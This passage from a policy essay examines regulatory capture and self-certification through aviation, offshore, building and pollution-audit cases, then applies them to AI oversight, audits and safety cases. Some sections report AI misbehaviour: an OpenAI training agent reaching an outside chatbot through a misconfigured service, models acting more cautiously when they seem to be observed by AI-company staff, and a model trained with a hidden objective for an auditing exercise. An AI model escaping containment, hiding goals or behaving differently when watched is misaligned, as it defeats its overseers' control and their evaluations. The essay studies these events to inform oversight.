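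The same few people also tend to hold several roles. By the time the Carnegie report on California's AI law appeared in November 2026, six of its 18 writers and advisers had changed posts, including those who joined Anthropic, OpenAI and a state agency. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, had earlier written a chapter for Carpenter and Moss's book on preventing capture.

The affiliations that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues listed show where people work, but they are not evidence of bias, because they don't show whether the prospect of a job affected anyone's advice. They do show how hard it would be to assemble a group that knows this subject and has no connection with the companies. A regulator that excluded everyone with such a connection might have few candidates left.

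### Keeping the expertise and limiting the bias

The usual reply to worries about capture is that a regulator without industry experts would be ignorant instead. The earlier model of delegation shows roughly when this is right. The expected loss from relying on a person's judgement is b² + v, where b is their bias and v is the error variance of their judgement. Suppose the error variance is 0.06 for an unbiased outsider and 0.02 for a recruit from the industry. The recruit does better unless their bias exceeds 0.2, or 12 minutes of fire protection in the refuge example. That is a large bias, so the reply is often right when the choice is between one expert and one novice.

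In the formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, making officials completely immune to capture is not generally the best policy. The industry produces useful information partly because doing so may win officials over, so it would have less reason to produce it if nobody could influence the regulator.

But a regulator can hire more than one person. Imagine that firms' safety cases have missed 100 hazards, of which 60 are slips by individual firms and 40 are things the whole industry overlooks. A recruit from the industry might catch 80 per cent of the slips and none of the rest, for a total of 48. An outsider who caught 30 per cent of each kind would find only 30. If team members worked independently, the recruit and the outsider would together find about 64 hazards, compared with about 58 for two industry recruits. The outsider, though less expert, adds more than a second industry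 recruit, who shares the first one's blind spots. The Gulf inspections also suggest that adding people to a team strengthens enforcement, whatever their background.

Cooling-off periods, which limit what officials may do after they leave, address the motive for which the evidence is strongest. Critics say they deter good recruits, but research on the present American rule suggests that it deters very few people. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that abolishing the rule would increase recruitment by only 0.1 per cent and leniency by 1.3 per cent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, gives different figures: 0.07 per cent for recruitment and almost 3 per cent for leniency.

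These findings may not apply to a much stricter rule or a much smaller field. The American rule restricts contact with the former agency, not employment. A safety official could therefore join a developer at once and help write its next safety case, as long as someone else presented it. A ban on taking the job would prevent this but would burden the official far more, especially in a field where knowledge goes out of date within a year. Bank regulators already had trouble keeping staff. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and the best educated left soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that further restrictions could make this worse unless the regulator also improved other parts of the job.

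Requiring officials to declare their interests takes little effort and excludes nobody. It would have exposed the offshore inspector who was negotiating with a company he inspected. But past employment, the easiest interest to declare, made little difference to decisions in either of the studies that measured it. The patent examiners favoured firms that might later hire them, and officials cannot declare jobs they have not been offered. A regulator could instead compare each official's decisions with those of colleagues on similar cases, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did, if it made enough decisions to reveal a pattern.

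Rotation prevents an official from spending years with one company. The lead inspectors in the Gulf already made sure that nobody inspected the same platform two years running. *A Tale of Repetition*, a study of restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010, found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than those who had been there before, after allowing for how strict each inspector was. It ruled out capture as the cause. Inspectors paid more attention on a first visit, and restaurants had learned to concentrate on whatever their usual inspector cared about.

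Rotating assessors between companies may be worthwhile even if none of them is captured, since a developer could learn which parts of a safety case its usual assessor reads closely. But an assessor who moves to a different AI company has to learn how its models, tests and internal systems work, which takes longer than the afternoon an inspector needs to learn a new restaurant kitchen. Until then, the assessor depends more heavily on what the company's staff explain.

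## Whether goal-setting leads to self-certification more than detailed rules do

Regulators have handed many assessment decisions over to companies, but in some of the best-documented cases they were enforcing detailed rules. Critics of goal-setting expect that regulators who depend on a company's staff for explanations will eventually stop making the decisions themselves and rely only on the company's own declaration.

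### How regulators hand over decisions

The work usually grows faster than the staff. Suppose an office has enough engineers to make 1,000 findings a year, each a decision that part of a design meets a requirement. If the industry needs 1,000 findings this year and that number grows by 7 per cent a year, it will need about 1,970 in ten years. Without more staff, the office must then either delay new products or let someone else make almost half the findings.

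The office delegates the easiest decisions to the firm first, such as whether a seat-belt anchor is strong enough. This is sensible because the firm's engineers already run the test, and an official who repeats the paperwork adds little. The office keeps the harder decisions, such as whether software that can move an aircraft's controls is safe.

But officials learn their job by making easy decisions. An engineer who has checked several hundred ordinary parts knows how designs tend to go wrong. Once the firm makes those decisions, the office has less work on which to train newcomers. Experienced staff who wanted to do engineering spend their days reviewing the firm's procedures, and some leave. After some years the office can no longer judge some of the hard questions it kept. Delegating those then looks as reasonable as delegating the easy ones did, because the firm's engineers are better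 qualified.

Refusals then become rare, even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose that wrongly delaying an aircraft would hurt an official's career three times as much as rightly stopping a bad one would help it. Objecting would then help the official on average only if they were more than 75 per cent sure the aircraft was bad. An engineer in daily practice might be 90 per cent sure about a flaw and object. A colleague who has spent five years reviewing procedures might be only 60 per cent sure about the same flaw and stay quiet, despite probably being right.

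A regulator could go through all of this under goals or detailed rules, though the type of rule may affect how quickly it happens. Judging an argument takes more skill than checking a measurement, so losing skill harms a regulator more under goals. The regulator also can't cite a violated clause when it rejects an argument. On the other hand, detailed rules produce thousands of small findings that are easy to hand over in batches, whereas an offshore safety case requires one decision about a whole installation. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

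### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an American airliner's design is fit to carry passengers. Its design standards are detailed, and it has long let engineers outside government judge on its behalf whether designs meet them. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that outsiders did more than 90 per cent of the certification work.

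Before 2009, the FAA chose individual engineers at Boeing and dealt with them directly. From 2009 it authorised the company as a whole, and Boeing chose and supervised the engineers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a programme of about 1,500 Boeing employees, or about one for every 33.

Delegation also grew during work on the 737 MAX. Each certification plan set out how one part of the design would comply with regulations. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

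The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and to move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could act repeatedly on a reading from a single sensor.

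The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension when they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result.

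In October 2018 a MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Specialists from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The agency had assigned too few specialists to the new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

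This is close to the sequence described above, with too few staff, growing delegation, and officials who no longer understood a critical system. But lost skill is only part of the explanation, because the panel also found that Boeing had withheld key information, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). A well-practised official would have been more likely to ask whether the software had changed, but might still not have thought to.

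The House report, written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It cited a 2016 company survey in which 39 per cent of responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying.

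The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international panel, which had no stake in American party politics, had criticised the FAA's oversight in similar terms a year earlier.

The MAX is only partly an example of detailed rules. Most of the FAA's standards are specific, but one broad requirement is that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be. The company rates the effect and argues that the design is safe enough for that rating. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. The detailed rules may have created much of the workload that the FAA delegated, but the fatal mistake was in the part of the assessment that most resembles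 a safety case, so a critic of goal-setting could fairly cite the MAX as partial support.

### What Congress changed and what it kept

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but requires the FAA to approve each new employee whom a company picks to make findings. Managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. Before it delegates findings on critical features, the FAA must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

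The Act also required an outside panel to study companies with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the programme to protect employees who act for the FAA, but managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and layoffs. A month earlier, a plug covering an unused door opening had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight.

A regulator can take back decisions it has delegated. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and for each new 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. But the FAA can take back the inspection of finished aircraft more easily than the assessment of flight-control software, because it still has many people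 who know how to inspect aircraft.

### The offshore regulator before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, which regulated the Gulf of Mexico before 2010, also enforced detailed rules, many of which it had copied from the American Petroleum Institute's standards. One rule concerned the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that is the last defence if oil and gas escape up a well. Operators had to submit information showing that its blades could cut through the drill pipe they were using.

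The official who approved BP's permit for the *Deepwater Horizon* well told investigators in May 2010 that he had not asked for the proof that a specific clause required. At the same hearings, a senior colleague agreed that the industry designed, built and installed blowout preventers without any government witness. Officials therefore accepted the operator's word. Vagueness in the law cannot explain this failure, because an official needed no engineering judgement to notice that the required proof was missing.

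Other decisions needed more skill. Four days before the blowout, BP asked to change its plan for sealing the well. The new plan included an unusually deep cement plug, and the agency approved it in less than 90 minutes. The agency's detailed rules did not require the pressure test that should have revealed a failed seal, or say how to interpret one, and nobody at the agency was looking for hazards that the rules had missed. BP's crew ran the test and misread the result.

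Britain has regulated North Sea platforms under both detailed rules and goals. Before the Piper Alpha disaster, detailed rules required every platform to have a certificate of fitness, and the government authorised six private bodies, including Lloyd's Register, to issue it. The change to goals ended this delegated certification. The HSE began to decide for itself whether to accept each safety case, while operators had to appoint independent specialists to verify critical equipment. Because operators choose and pay these specialists, critics could call this a step towards self-certification. But public officials now had more power to refuse a platform permission to operate, which was the main decision.

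### Grenfell Tower

A similar failure also happened under a goal-based rule, in English building control. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower with aluminium panels filled with polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The law required only that the outside walls "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. The builders could choose how to meet that requirement.

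The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that three manufacturers, Arconic, Kingspan and Celotex, "engaged in deliberate and sustained strategies" to mislead the market, as Cedrec's *Grenfell report exposes failures and corporate dishonesty* (2024) reports. Arconic, which made the panels, held back test results showing that they burned much worse when folded into boxes, which is how Grenfell's builders used them. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test rig in 2014 and left them out of its account of the test. Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, relied for years on a 2005 test of a product it had since changed.

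Being suspicious of missing evidence would not have helped an official here, because the Celotex report showed a pass and gave no reason to suspect that it left out any boards.

The building control department of Kensington and Chelsea council was responsible for checking the refurbishment. As a public body, it could have refused to certify the work, but it issued a completion certificate in 2016. One surveyor had been handling more than 100 projects, so staff shortages played a part here too, although the council did not formally delegate anything.

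Competition also weakened building control's position. Since the 1980s, builders in England had been able to hire a private "approved inspector" instead of using the council, so councils and private inspectors competed for their fees. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that builders saw building control mainly as a source of help, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*. It also found that the National House Building Council, a large private provider of inspections, had failed to keep this work free of commercial pressure, according to another law firm, Beale & Co. Council departments faced a similar conflict because they also competed for work, and an inspector who was too strict risked losing the next project to a less strict one.

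The goal's own contribution is less clear. The word "adequately" gave busy surveyors no number to enforce, and a simple ban on combustible cladding, like the one ministers introduced for tall residential buildings in 2018, would have been much easier to apply. But the official guidance that came with the goal did contain a detailed standard, Class 0, for how readily a wall's surface could spread flame. The polyethylene panels had a certificate linking them to that standard. Many people in the industry treated Class 0 as the whole requirement, so a detailed test that measured the wrong property was partly to blame.

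Critics have one good historical argument, which is that go

-based rules and private checking have been introduced together. England replaced detailed building rules with goals and opened building control to private inspectors at almost the same time, under legislation of 1984. New Zealand's 1991 Act also combined a performance-based code with private certifiers, and builders later put up thousands of leaky houses under it. But governments that want to reduce the burden of regulation may like both ideas, in which case goals and weak checking will often appear together without either causing the other.

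Parliament has since separated goal-setting from the developer's choice of who approves the building. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the developer of a tall residential building in England must seek approval from a new national regulator and cannot choose a different one. The fire requirement is still a goal, alongside the ban on combustible materials. The new regulator turned back many early applications, and approvals took months longer than the planned 12 weeks. Developers complained about the cost of the delay. Refusals became common again because applicants could no longer go elsewhere.

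### What these cases can show

These cases show that detailed rules do not always prevent self-certification. They cannot show that goals and detailed rules are equally prone to it, because all of them are disasters that led to inquiries. A regulator that allowed just as much self-certification but had no disaster would not have attracted an inquiry.

There is also no base rate, because nobody knows what proportion of hazardous systems come under goals rather than detailed rules. Suppose detailed rules govern 90 per cent and goals govern 10 per cent, and each approach has had two disasters in which the regulator had effectively given up its decision. The rate of such disasters would be nine times higher under goals, but if the proportions were reversed, it would be nine times higher under detailed rules. Most regimes mix the two approaches anyway, as the FAA's does.

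Detailed rules can be combined with either self-certification or government approval, as they are in car safety. American standards specify crash tests down to the position of the dummy, yet each manufacturer certifies its own cars. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, tests a sample after they go on sale. The European Union also has detailed standards, but a national authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. Goals can also be combined with either way of checking.

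| | A public authority decides before use | The firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rules** | Cars in the European Union | Cars in the United States |
| **Goals** | Offshore platforms in Britain | Most high-risk AI systems in the European Union |

A legislature thus has to choose both how specific the rules should be and who decides whether a firm has met them. Goals may still make the public authority's job harder and therefore more expensive. That would create a tendency towards self-certification, which a government could offset by paying for more staff.

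The National Academies committee that sorted rules into four types in 2018 declined to rank them. It thought the usual lists of advantages and disadvantages were too general to guide a regulator, because results depend on how a particular rule works, what the firms are capable of and whether the regulator can enforce it. Both general duties and equipment standards can be strict or empty. The committee also found little evidence on how well each type prevents rare disasters. It advised regulators to start from the hazard and their own capacity rather than from a preference for one type of rule.

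### Internal control under the EU's AI Act

Some AI laws let companies certify their own compliance from the start, rather than after years of delegation by a regulator. Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy and effective human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the company checks its own compliance through a procedure called "internal control".

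A company whose software ranks job applicants can certify it under the Act without needing any outside body to agree. The company first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act. It then examines its own technical documents to decide whether the software meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match those documents. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

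There are exceptions. The company needs an outside assessor for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, unless it has fully applied recognised standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the checks the law already requires for that product.

The Act's preamble defends internal control partly on the grounds that professional certifiers have limited experience with AI, and describes the restriction on outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. This argument, again from scarce expertise, may well be correct, but assessors gain experience by assessing systems, and under internal control they have few to assess.

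Before sale, then, only people inside the company can block a system, apart from customers who decide not to buy it. After sale, national authorities can demand the company's documents, in some cases obtain the source code, and order the system off the market. For most companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority needs a reason to investigate, and it may not get one from a rejected job applicant, who is unlikely to know that a faulty ranking was responsible.

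The Act as originally passed would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under internal control, a company without a recognised standard has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and then certify that it has achieved it.

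### OpenAI's safety cases

Frontier developers have begun to write safety cases, though no law requires anyone outside the company to accept them. OpenAI published initial guidelines in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

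OpenAI's training safety guidelines include more internal challenge than many industrial firms have. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, the team responsible for a training run argues that it is safe. A colleague outside that work then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. The run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

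In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

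All the people who can refuse under these arrangements therefore work for OpenAI or sit on its foundation's board. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework by August 2026. Individual vetoes are a stronger check than advice because one worried executive could stop a run that the others wanted.

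The company also decides how much risk to accept. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, OpenAI defines the levels of risk, tests its models against them and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It can release a model without California or the EU approving that reasoning. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But the Commission's enforcement powers mostly concern models already on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

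On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An 11-day pause is a significant setback for a company in a close race, so it is evidence that people inside can say no. But it is easier to stop after an alarm than to reject a colleague's argument when nothing has happened yet.

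In the earlier model of delegation, a firm with a bias of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.06 did worse than a fixed rule. If dissent reports and vetoes inside the firm halved that variance, the loss would fall to 0.07, below the fixed rule's 0.083, and delegation would become the better choice. But the part of the loss that comes from bias would remain as long as the reviewers shared the firm's interest in moving fast. Someone outside the firm would have to address it, or the reviewers would need enough protection to act against the firm's interest.

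Many of the Boeing employees with formal authority to act for the FAA still felt pressure from managers, which shows why protection matters. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and that people could now lose their jobs for conduct considered normal a month earlier. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company defended the decision and said it had dismissed the researchers for a "breach of trust".

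The two sides disagree about what happened, and neither account shows that OpenAI punished anyone for criticising a safety case. Other employees may be affected whichever account is right. An employee who has to write a dissent report needs to know which kinds of disagreement are safe to express, and the letter says that people at the company were no longer sure.

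## Whether outside auditors can supply the missing check

An outside auditor is not the developer's employee, but it can still lose the developer's business by writing a harsh report. If the state has too few experts to challenge a developer's safety argument, it could require the developer to submit the argument to a private specialist. The state could then act on the specialist's report. Officials would still need to know whether the auditor was competent and honest, but they would not have to understand the technology nearly as well as the developer does. Many governments already rely on private auditors for company accounts, food safety and pollution.

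In almost all these markets, the firm chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. A strict auditor may therefore lose work to a lenient one, just as a strict building inspector in England risked losing the next project. Economists had studied this conflict of interest mostly in theory until a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured it.

### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 a court order had required the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew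 their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Few people believed the audit results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them. The industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

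The researchers randomly placed 233 of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor by lot. A central fund paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these "back-checks". The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

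Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, across all pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

Under the old rules, nearly three readings in ten falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about four-fifths. Auditors under the old rules also tended to report figures just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particles in boiler smoke, 73 per cent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of back-checks. Auditors under the new rules still put 39 per cent of readings in that range, compared with 14 per cent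 of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. The reform therefore did not work simply by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This supports Makkai and Braithwaite's view that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on a fixed trait. But the auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so the trial provides little evidence about the friendships and shared assumptions that develop over years of working together.

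About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories.

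The way the regulator penalised factories probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its responses to readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit. Only factories likely to face a serious penalty therefore had much reason to respond to honest audits.

### Which parts of the reform need a measurable result

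The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, but some results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories still under the old rules. Higher fees alone cannot explain the results, since a firm that worked under both sets of rules had the same total income whichever factory it was visiting.

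Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If nobody checked the audits, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe.

A small calculation shows what changes when results are hard to measure. Let G be what an auditor gains from a false report, q the chance of a back-check, d the chance that the back-check exposes the falsehood, and L what the auditor then loses. An auditor who cares only about money will lie if

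G > q × d × L.

Suppose a favourable report brings £1 million in future business (G) and q is 0.2, as in Gujarat. If a back-check always exposes a false report, a loss of just over £5 million deters lying. If it exposes only one in four, the loss has to exceed £20 million, which may be more than the auditor is worth. If someone else assigns and pays the auditor, so that G falls to £100,000, a loss of just over £2 million is enough with the same weak back-check. Independent assignment and central payment therefore matter more when results are hard to measure, and neither requires any measurement.

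A second team can easily check a pollution measurement by repeating it. The same is true of some claims about AI, such as how often a model completes a given hacking task. But no one can measure the chance that a model will one day escape its developer's control. If an auditor's tests missed that danger, a second team could repeat them, get the same result, and also be wrong.

Regulators could instead plant a known fault and see whether the auditor finds it, as the drug factory manager in Braithwaite's study did with understrength samples. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by David Rahman on contracts that use such tests. In a similar test in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained an AI model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal parameters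 and training data. Planted faults can therefore test auditors' skill and show what access they need, although faults that nobody designed may be harder to find.

The Gujarat results suggest four questions to ask of any audit scheme: who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, and who can act on the findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent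 board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors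 have no deadline for finishing.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with almost anyone. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them, or agree to leave the main risks out of its review. The gap is real, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from the stricter standards she wants.

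The accord therefore leaves auditors in much the same position as those under Gujarat's old rules, because each company hires its own. They are worse placed in one respect, since they report to the company's board, while Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a factory. The board committee is still useful. Boeing's employees who acted for the FAA answered to managers with aircraft to deliver. Such managers would find it harder to silence an auditor with direct access to independent directors, although those directors also have a duty to the company's shareholders.

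### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much deeper access on 12 September, in an essay that urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

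Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Wagner's account of information capture leads to the same conclusion.

Chiodo nevertheless called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He said auditors who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the people they are judging as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Resident nuclear inspectors run a similar risk, but they work for a public agency that can move them to another plant and back them with legal powers. An evaluator whom Anthropic admits voluntarily would have neither protection. The company could end the arrangement,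 which would in effect give it a veto over who evaluated it.

The critics also object to Anthropic's right to remove material from the published findings. Amodei would limit this to proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, and would not let the company remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects the company to decide what to remove on political and commercial grounds. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers. A regulator could reduce the problem by reading the full version and ruling on disputed passages, which takes much less expertise than writing the report.

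Embedded evaluators may also get misleading answers from the model itself. In August researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently on the same tasks when only the user's apparent identity changes. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator working inside a company might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

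Chiodo suggests observing a model when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary conversations does not help anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, because samples of real use would show whether a model behaves as well as it did in tests but would not reveal a danger that has not yet appeared.

### A standards authority run by the industry

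Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body to write common rules. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). News of a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, followed nine days later. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

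The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the body is expected to set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. As of late September, nobody had explained what powers the body would have to enforce these standards.

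Certification could fill the gap that Desai found in the accord. It could also shift the conflict of interest to the certifying body, because the developers would run it and so decide who may audit them. An auditor could then lose its certificate, and all its clients, for being too strict. The developers might equally use certification to exclude lenient auditors, since a disaster at one developer would damage them all.

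The planners used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, as their model. Brokers fund FINRA, but the law requires almost all firms that deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. The SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. A body with no government oversight would copy FINRA's funding but lack the government-backed powers that make brokers obey it.

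Membership is another open question. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments. Some in the industry worry that the standards could become a barrier to competitors.

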